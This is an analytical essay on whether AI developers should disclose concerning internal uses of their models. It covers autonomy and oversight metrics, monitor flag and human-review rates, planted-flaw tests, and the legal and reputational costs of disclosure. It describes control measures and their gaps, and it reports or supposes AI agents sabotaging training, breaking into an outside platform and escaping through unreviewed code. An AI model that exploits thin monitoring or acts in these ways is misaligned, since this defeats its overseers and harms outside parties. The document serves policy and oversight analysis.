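# Disclosing AI uses that look concerning: the reputational and regulatory risks to developers, and whether early disclosure serves them

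## Internal AI use and the argument for reporting it

Internal use is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, especially to build, test or monitor other models. A model may write the code that trains its successor, generate part of the training data, run experiments, score other models on tests, or check their work for signs of misbehaviour. Much of this happens before the model is available to the public, and people review only some of it. Disclosing this work can bring bad press, investigations and lawsuits, so developers have a reason to say little. The argument for reporting is that a developer does better by finding concerning uses early and disclosing them promptly.

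The most detailed public account of internal AI use comes from a developer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, works on the company's systems. Before code changes are merged, an automated Claude reviewer checks them for bugs and security flaws. Another copy of Claude judges whether a coding session succeeded. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a few lines of text. About two hours later, Claude had found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix.

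Research work can run longer with less direction. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents (models that act over many steps with tools) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another for 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who had worked on it for a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic picked these examples, so they probably show internal use at its best.

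Employees of AI companies often use a different model from the one customers get, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the differences. Companies commonly keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with research. An internal model may read proprietary code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Staff with the right permissions can also rewrite the model's standing instructions.

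That access makes internal use risky. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of danger: a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses it. Either could sabotage research, carry out something like a large cyberattack, or copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company. Sabotage is the hardest of these to notice. A model that corrupts the next model's training data or tests could pass a flaw on to later models, and the damage could compound.

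How long developers use a model internally before release varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. Delaney and colleagues thought in April that these periods had been getting shorter. By late November, the worry was that they would get longer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

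In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen for commercial reasons. He points out that releasing a model takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal review that does nothing to speed up research. A release can also provoke a reaction from the public or the government that internal use of the same model would not. Patel's forecast is based on incentives, and revenue from customers is an incentive to release models. If he is right, though, the uses that most need outside scrutiny will increasingly involve models that no outsider has tried.

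### Why outsiders cannot see it

When a developer releases an AI system publicly, outsiders learn about it whether or not the developer wants them to. Users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Internal use has no customers, so it produces none of this information. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know where to look, but can compel developers to provide it only if they are already looking. Other dangerous industries have ways to avoid this problem. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

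Developers do not dispute this. The summary of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) begins with the statement that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Published test scores show what a model can do on a fixed set of tasks, but not which tasks the company has handed over to AI or who checks the results.

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, argues that such a check could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development. A test of the finished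 model also doesn't examine the company's own practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

Information about internal AI use also gets out through leaks and accidents, so Kwon and Casper slightly overstate the case when they write that it gets out only when companies choose to disclose it. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and the Hugging Face break-in became known because it had a victim outside the company. Leaks and accidents are irregular and tend to reveal the worst news first, and the developer can't control their timing. A developer deciding whether to report a use therefore cannot assume that it will stay secret if unreported.

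### Whom a developer can tell

Disclosure means telling someone outside the company, whether the public, a regulator or a trusted third party, and the choice of audience matters a great deal.

The public learns about internal use from documents that developers publish, such as the system card that accompanies a new model, a periodic risk report or a blog post. Anyone can read these, including journalists, rivals, litigants and thieves, so developers have the strongest reasons to trim them. Developers can tell a regulator more in confidence, although the regulator can also punish them. California law already requires large developers to file summaries of the risks from internal use. Delaney and colleagues would divide a report between the two audiences. Most of what concerns misbehaving models could go into a public summary, while the defences against malicious insiders would go to the regulator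 in a confidential annex, because publishing those defences would help insiders evade them.

A trusted third party is an outside evaluator or auditor who sees non-public information under an agreement about what it may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such an agreement works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Readers could therefore learn what an evaluator who had seen the evidence concluded, but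 they had little means of checking those conclusions.

Outside evaluators are gaining more access to developers' internal AI use. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading developers committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and internal use. The same document warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings don't influence decisions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an early attempt in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models in internal use try to subvert the controls on them, among other things. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work, so readers can at least learn what the evaluators could not examine.

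### What a developer would report

Any rule about reporting internal use has to define what counts as internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper define it similarly. Under this definition, a model that writes training code stops counting as internally deployed once it is released, even though its work inside the company has not changed.

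Four researchers who proposed a disclosure framework in 2026 define an internally deployed model by the work it does, whether or not customers can also use it. The model must carry out "privileged tasks" within the developer, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operating infrastructure. These include AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, model evaluation, safety research and maintaining core systems. The researchers treat unreleased models as a separate problem because outsiders find it especially hard to judge how capable these models are and how much harm their theft would cause.

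Delaney and colleagues' definition falls between the other two. It covers unreleased models, and also released ones that run inside the company with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The task-based definition is the most useful of the three for judging what will look bad when disclosed, because outsiders are usually alarmed by what a model does and who is watching it, and its release date has little to do with either.

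The framework sorts what a developer might report into four categories. Capabilities covers how far internal models have pulled ahead of public ones. Safety mitigations covers the monitoring and other safeguards around the models, and whether anyone has tried to defeat them. Governance takes in the uses that the company prohibits, who has access, how employees can raise concerns, what incidents have occurred and how often managers revisit the rules. The remaining category, usage, contains three questions:

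- Which tasks do the models carry out?
- How long do they work without a person steering them?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline, the code and data that produce a new model, does a human expert review?

The second question covers autonomy, meaning how much a model does, and for how long, without a human directing it. The third covers human oversight, meaning review, approval or interruption by people rather than monitoring by other models. Honest answers to these two questions can embarrass a company, which a list of tasks seldom does. Suppose a developer reports that its models work for days without human direction and that experts read a small fraction of the changes the models make. It has then disclosed a concerning use, one that an outsider could see as too autonomous or too weakly overseen. The use may be safe, perhaps because automated checks catch more errors than tired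 engineers would, but the reader of a short report can't tell.

The four researchers include the question about expert review in the four disclosures they would ask for first, because the figure takes little effort to provide. They accept that it could expose gaps in oversight, and suggest that it may belong in private reports to regulators. They favour a high-level public report alongside fuller, confidential ones for regulators and trusted third parties. They propose that developers update their reports every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly.

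### The argument about concerning uses

Why would a company volunteer answers that make it look careless? The framework's reply, which concerns the developer's own interest and leaves the public's aside, comes down to five steps:

1. Disclosing that a model works with high autonomy or low human oversight can attract scrutiny from the public or from regulators.
2. High-level summaries, which name kinds of use and safeguards but leave out specific systems, figures and incidents, reduce the damage to the developer's public reputation.
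3. Such summaries cannot stop regulators or trusted third parties from finding the practice itself concerning.
4. A developer that identifies concerning uses early can fix them before they lead to incidents or to enforcement actions, meaning formal steps by a public authority such as a lawsuit, a fine or a binding order.
5. So identifying them early is in the developer's interest.

Steps 1 and 3 are concessions, and step 2 offers relief with only one of the three audiences, so the argument depends almost entirely on step 4. That step makes two predictions. The first is that a developer that spots a weakly supervised use in time can fix it before something goes wrong. The second is that public authorities will impose no penalty, or a lighter one, for a problem that has been fixed. The first could be right and the second wrong, since a company might prevent the accident and still face a regulator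 who objects that the practice ever existed.

The conclusion also covers only identification, in which a developer finds its own concerning uses, and not disclosure, in which it tells someone else. A company could accept all five steps, search its systems thoroughly, fix what it found and tell nobody. A case for disclosure also requires that the duty to report is what makes companies look, or that outsiders spot weaknesses insiders miss. Both are plausible, but the four researchers acknowledge, when they discuss governance, that pressure to publish could instead discourage a developer from examining its practices too closely, for fear of having to disclose what it finds.

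The obvious fixes are to shorten the time a model works alone or to assign more experts to review, and both slow the research that internal use is meant to speed up. The developer benefits overall only if the incidents and penalties it avoids would have harmed it more than the fix does.

The framework covers step 4 in one sentence and gives no evidence for it. It cites no developer that avoided an incident or an enforcement action by catching a concerning use early, and it makes no comparison with industries where companies have reported their own failings for decades. Step 4 is therefore a guess about how accidents happen and how regulators behave, and the case for early disclosure depends on whether that guess is right.

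## Which uses look concerning, and how autonomy and oversight are measured

A use is concerning if it looks worrying to outsiders, whether or not it is dangerous or unlawful. How dangerous it is depends on what the model can reach and what would stop it from doing harm, while its legality depends on what a statute or regulator requires. Thousands of agents tidying old code inside a sealed computing environment would alarm many newspaper readers but could do little damage. A two-line change to the data that trains the next model could do a lot of damage without anyone outside noticing. A company that files a required risk summary late has broken a rule, even if the uses it describes are harmless.

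Current rules barely address autonomy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the source of the argument for early identification, describes two of them. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks them to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Neither specifies which details to disclose, caps the hours a model may work alone, or sets a minimum share of its work for people to review. A developer could leave a model running for a week and comply with both, as long as it assessed, managed and reported the risk.

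The danger also depends on the controls around the model, which Apollo Research argues matter just as much as the model itself. The same model, working alone for the same number of hours, may be safe in one company and unsafe in another with weaker controls.

A Fortune headline blurred these distinctions in October 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning that labs run models "with the safeguards off" behind closed doors. The researchers it quoted, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, had said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Switching safeguards off sounds reckless. Not having deployed them could be just as bad, or it could describe a research model with very limited access, and readers can't tell which from either phrase.

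### How much the models do alone

Nearly all the public figures on internal autonomy and oversight come from developers' voluntary statements. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collected them for Apollo Research in November. It defines "handoff" as the gradual transfer of AI research and development to AI agents, until no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work. Pistillo and colleagues wrote it to alert policymakers, so they had reason to choose the starkest figures, but the companies reported the underlying numbers themselves.

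The simplest measure of autonomy is how long an agent works without human steering, which Charnock and colleagues ask developers to report only roughly, as seconds, minutes, hours or days. Companies count this time in different ways. Claude diagnosed the crashing training jobs in about two hours, but Anthropic estimated that the same work would take a person two to three days. The 800 hours in Anthropic's AI safety project are a total across agents working in parallel, so no single agent necessarily ran for long. The 12-hour tasks that Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 could manage are tasks that take people 12 hours. Unless a company explains how it counted, an answer of "days" could refer to work that took an agent only a few hours.

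Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This success rate is evidence of what the agents can do, but it doesn't show how often staff let them work alone or who checks the result.

OpenAI also compares its agents' running time with its researchers' working time. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its research organisation used 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday in November 2026. When the ratio was lower, Popular AI (2026) explained in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that an agent workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves in it. If the November figure uses the same unit, it equals about 46 hours of running time per human workday, or roughly two agents running day and night for each researcher.

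Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had passed 80% by May 2026 and 90% by November. It is now almost useless as a measure of autonomy, since it can rise only a few more points however much autonomy grows. It is also a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. Engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its research staff estimated in March that Claude had multiplied their output by about four. METR's outside assessment, as Pistillo and colleagues report it, found that AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

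The most informative measure so far is an automation scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large pieces of the work under close human direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve. In August 2026, Anthropic placed more than 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above. It placed 26% at AL4, up from under 1% in February, and found that Claude did no measured part of the work fully autonomously.

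A Chinese technology report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at these shares. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels, so the 26% figure is Claude's rating of its own work. Whether Claude counts as collaborating or leading depends on how closely people directed each task, and a different grader might draw the line elsewhere.

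An average automation level can also hide the most worrying case, in which agents lead every task in one line of research, from designing experiments to interpreting them. This can happen even when people take some part in most of a company's work. Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report automation levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research that AI leads throughout.

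Developers have handed over less of the decision-making. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Pistillo and colleagues propose that each developer list the decisions it will never delegate, such as approving a large training run or weakening the oversight of agents, and describe any occasion when an agent made one anyway. Anthropic has said that it may require human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

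### How much people check

OpenAI's figure for human review comes from the system that monitors its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran the system for five months over tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts and were sent to staff for review. If "tens of millions" means 10 million to 100 million, that is 0.001% to 0.01% of trajectories, the range that Pistillo and colleagues use. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests, so ordinary work produced fewer than 1,000.

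This percentage measures how often the monitor raised an alert. It would fall if the models behaved better or if the monitor became less sensitive, so a low value on its own is not evidence of good or bad oversight.

Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, or session records, that its agents produce. Pistillo and colleagues work it out from other figures. A monitoring system that examines completed work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people review about 50 of those transcripts. The calculation runs as follows:

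- At two flags per thousand, the weekly total is 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts.
- At one flag per thousand, it is 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million.
- People review 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05% of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000.
- People review between 50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005% and 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001% of all transcripts, or at most one in a million.

The same 50 reviews therefore give a rate 500 to 1,000 times lower when divided by all transcripts instead of flagged ones. Both calculations are correct, but they cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and count only dedicated safety reviews, so they leave out engineers who read Claude's code before merging it. There is clearly a lot of this everyday contact, since Anthropic also found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

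The percentage also doesn't reflect how the 50 transcripts were chosen. Suppose 50 of the 50 million transcripts in a week recorded serious misbehaviour. A reviewer who picked 50 at random would have about a one in 20,000 chance of seeing any of them. If the monitoring system ranked all the transcripts perfectly and the reviewer read the top 50, the reviewer would see every one. In both cases people review 0.0001% of transcripts.

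Automated checks cover far more activity than human reviewers do. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic screens every agent action on the platform before it happens. In August, the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions. People reviewed roughly 200 transcripts that month.

### How the figures read in a headline

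The headlines in this table are invented, but each is a fair compression of a real figure.

| Published figure | Possible headline | What the headline leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of the code Anthropic merged | "AI writes almost all of Anthropic's code" | Engineers set the goals, and an automated reviewer checks changes before they merge |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | "AI runs a quarter of Anthropic's research" | People still supervise, correct and approve this work |
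| About 30,000 agents work at Anthropic at any one time | "30,000 AIs loose inside Anthropic" | What the agents can access, and the screening of their actions |
| OpenAI uses 5.7 agent workdays per human workday | "AI outworks OpenAI's staff six to one" | The ratio compares hours, not results |
| OpenAI escalated 0.001–0.01% of coding trajectories | "OpenAI staff check one AI session in 10,000, at most" | An automated monitor examined the sessions first, and few set off an alert |
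| Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week | "Humans see one in a million of Claude's sessions" | Engineers' everyday review, and whatever happens on other platforms |

The headlines news outlets ran were mostly milder. Soni reported early in the article that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Campbell (2026) put the contested verb in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* was less precise, because readers could take "its own code" to mean the code for Claude itself, when the figure covers all the code Anthropic merges into its codebase.

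Policy advocates used the 26% figure more pointedly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, testified before a US Senate subcommittee 13 days after Anthropic published it. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) accurately cites the rise from under 1% to 26% under a heading about capabilities outpacing alignment, the effort to make models reliably do what their developers intend. Anthropic had published the figure to give the public a better view of AI development, and Hobbhahn used it to argue that this development was dangerous.

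### When appearances mislead

A company can have a much lower rate of human review than a rival and still have much better oversight. Suppose its staff read only one transcript in a million, but automated monitors cover 99% of activity and catch 95% of the serious flaws there, and people deal correctly with 90% of what the monitors catch. The company then stops 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 85%, of serious flaws. A rival whose engineers read every change but notice only half the flaws stops 50%.

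It is uncertain whether any real developer resembles the company with the 85% catch rate. There is some evidence that automated checks catch problems that people miss. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found others. Anthropic calculated that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, all of which had got past its engineers. That is a real gain, though the review would still have missed the other two thirds.

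There is far less evidence about the human reviewers who check what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of them. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its reviewers or the AI summaries they receive, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the step that reduces 100,000 flags to 50 works.

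Pistillo and colleagues propose testing oversight directly. A developer would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, throughout its agents' work and report the share that both monitors and people miss. Other sectors already run similar tests. American airport security projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that screeners watch, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Such tests probably understate the miss rate somewhat, since reviewers and models both behave differently when they suspect a test. Even so, a miss rate would be far more useful than the percentage of transcripts that people open.

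The same proposal would measure how long people take to deal with a problem after a monitor flags it. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of flags could cause much longer delays. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, although reviewers would presumably speed up in an emergency.

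A developer that reports expert review of every change to its training pipeline appears to have strong oversight, but the experts may be approving work they have barely read. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024. Claude writes most of it, which frees time for review, but an engineer who doubled the hours spent on review would still spend only a quarter as much time on each line as before. Anthropic has reported that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

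People may also defer to an agent when they make larger decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant worked with an AI agent covertly assigned to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time, but the figure is hard to interpret because Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often participants would have chosen it unaided. They suggest a test that does not need this baseline, in which a developer gives its decision-makers some proposals it knows to be flawed and counts how many they overrule.

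Long unsupervised runs look worrying too, but their length indicates little about risk unless we also know what the model can access. Pistillo and colleagues plot autonomy against the resources an agent can use without asking permission, such as computing power, live training runs and the tests used to judge new models. An agent that spends four days making code run faster, with no network connection, no access to model weights and no link to live systems, is highly autonomous, but the worst it can do during the run is waste computing time. The risk comes later, if staff put its code into the training pipeline, so a careful review at that point is more useful than supervising every hour of the run.

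By contrast, Claude's work on the crashing training jobs was a short task on a live computing cluster. A disclosure form that recorded only hours would make the harmless four-day run look more alarming.

A use of AI can look more concerning than it is if only a tiny share of the model's work is reviewed or the model runs for a long time. The risk is lower than it appears when tests with planted flaws show that oversight works, or when the model has no access to anything sensitive. Full review and short runs can also give false reassurance, because reviewers may approve work they have not understood or the model may be able to change live systems. Outsiders can rarely tell which applies, because developers have published many counts of activity and very few test results. A developer that discloses only the counts risks alarming readers while withholding evidence that might reassure them.

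## What disclosure can cost a developer

Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer may attract scrutiny by reporting that its models work alone for long periods or that people check few of the models' actions. They discuss this risk only briefly and do not quantify it. A company deciding what to publish would also need to know how much trust it might lose, how a regulator or a plaintiff could use the report, and what its rivals could learn from it.

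Competitors are the easiest audience to guard against. Charnock and colleagues point out that describing where models work in the training pipeline could reveal a company's methods, and that details of its models and computing could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. Competitors who learn of a large shift of computing towards internal use might even respond by automating their own research faster. The suggested remedies are to delay publication, to report relative figures instead of raw ones, and to give specifics only to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. These should work for the most embarrassing figures, which are the hours a model works alone and the share of its changes that experts review. Those figures reveal little about how a company trains its models, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them.

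### Public trust

The closest evidence on trust comes from ordinary workplaces. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from writing and analysis to art, and the AI users included supervisors, subordinates and professors. The researchers varied only whether AI's help with the work was disclosed.

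Trust fell significantly in each experiment, Schilke explained in the Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. According to the vendor Datbot's account of the research, investors trusted an advertiser 18% less after learning that AI had helped make its advertisement, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. On a seven-point scale, an 18% fall would lower a rating of 5 to 4.1.

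Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty persisted when they framed the disclosure differently, when they made it mandatory or voluntary, and when participants already knew about the AI use. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. They argue that people see relying on AI as less legitimate because it departs from the proper way to do the job.

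People who didn't disclose their AI use avoided the loss of trust only as long as nobody found out. In another account from the University of Arizona, the researchers report that being found out later erodes trust even more than disclosing does. They also caution that the penalty for disclosure may fade as AI use becomes normal.

These results apply only partly to AI developers. Most of the experiments concerned individuals, although the investors were judging a firm. People already assume that an AI company uses AI, so they should find it less shocking that Claude writes code at Anthropic than that a professor let a chatbot grade essays. But the people in the experiments admitted only to using AI, while a developer disclosing a concerning use also admits that hardly anyone checks it. If people penalize disclosure because the use seems improper, admitting to the lack of checking could do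 more damage, because the public expects people to be in charge of systems that their own makers call dangerous. Disclosure probably lowers trust in developers too, but the percentages from the experiments don't transfer, and a fall in trust may cost a company little if its customers keep buying.

### Statements as evidence in court

A plaintiff can easily use a company's published statements against it. Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. But the US Federal Rules of Evidence and California's Evidence Code both let a party use its opponent's own statements. A plaintiff can therefore quote a developer's risk report to show that oversight was weak. The developer generally cannot rely on the report alone to show that oversight was good, and would have to call witnesses or find another exception to the hearsay rule.

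Such a report can help prove that the company knew about a danger. Suppose a developer reports in March that experts review 5% of the changes its models make to its code, and that the rest could contain security flaws. In June, an agent escapes through one of those flaws and damages a hospital's network. To win a negligence claim, the hospital must show, among other things, that a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm, and it can offer the March report as evidence. Knowing about the danger can also increase what the developer owes, since California allows punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, against a defendant that wilfully and consciously disregarded other people's safety.

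The same report can make an earlier assurance look misleading. If the developer's website had promised in January that people check everything its models do, the March figure would be evidence of deception even if no agent ever escaped. The mistake would be the January promise, but the honest report would make it much easier to prove that the promise was false.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, relying on safety assurances of this kind. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and suitable for families when it was not. Florida law sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so a company may be liable even if it avoided learning about a problem. The attorney general also named OpenAI's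 chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and deployment. The case concerns a consumer product, but a plaintiff could make the same argument about assurances on internal use.

Jurors may also punish a company for having studied a risk. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a scenario about a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the carmaker had analysed the risk beforehand. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risks against costs, and even a sound analysis did not make an award less likely.

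This kind of analysis puts a money value on each life that a safety measure would save, so a company that uses a higher value will pay for more safety measures. Perversely, in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, companies that followed government practice and used a higher value faced larger penalties. The figure acted as an anchor, a starting number that pulled the penalties upwards.

Real cases suggest that the effect also occurs outside surveys. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over severe burns to passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The trial judge later cut the sum to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's own analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds the experimental result unsurprising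 after the uproar over the Ford Pinto. Ford had decided against a safety change because it would have cost eleven dollars per car.

The experiment is better evidence about identifying a risk than about disclosing it. Viscusi compared companies that had analysed a risk with companies that had not, and did not test whether publishing the analysis made matters worse. A plaintiff can often obtain an unpublished analysis through discovery, the exchange of documents before a trial. A developer that finds a concerning use, writes it down and carries on takes on much of this legal risk even if it tells nobody, so it has some reason not to look for such uses.

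A developer that finds thin review and hires more reviewers has a better account to give a jury than Ford had, but the presentation also matters. In a later experiment in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

### What the 2026 cases rest on

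On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices.

The plaintiffs quote the companies at length in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The opening paragraphs cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". The plaintiffs also cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and they list incidents in which AI agents attacked or deceived outsiders, drawing mainly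 on press reports. The forecasts are about AI in general, and neither they nor the incident accounts cover how long models work alone inside a company or how much of that work people check.

The complaint's opening touches on internal use only indirectly, by alleging that the companies expect AI to begin improving itself soon without human intervention. The remedy addresses internal use much more directly, since the plaintiffs want to prohibit AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research aimed at more capable AI, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, among the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26%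 of its research and development would be obvious evidence for that part of the case.

Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for such a sweeping order much weaker. No court had ruled on the suit by November 13. Even if the suit fails, the defendants will have paid legal fees and faced weeks of headlines.

One of the quoted documents was legally required, because companies that want to sell shares to the American public must tell investors about the risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic warns in the filing that AI systems may take harmful actions as they become more autonomous and operate "with less human oversight". The filing also covers "catastrophic or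 existential risks to humanity", as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic amended the filing on November 10. Two days later, the nonprofits quoted the company's admission that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could hardly have left this risk out, because investors can sue a company over risks it doesn't disclose.

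Promises to be careful can bring lawsuits too. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. The same companies also face a suit for developing AI too fast. Plaintiffs can already draw on many of their public statements, so one more paragraph about internal use probably adds less legal risk for them than it would for an obscure company.

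The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has investigated the developers more directly. On October 14, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, which compel a company to hand over evidence. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Marketing is included because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with the company's records.

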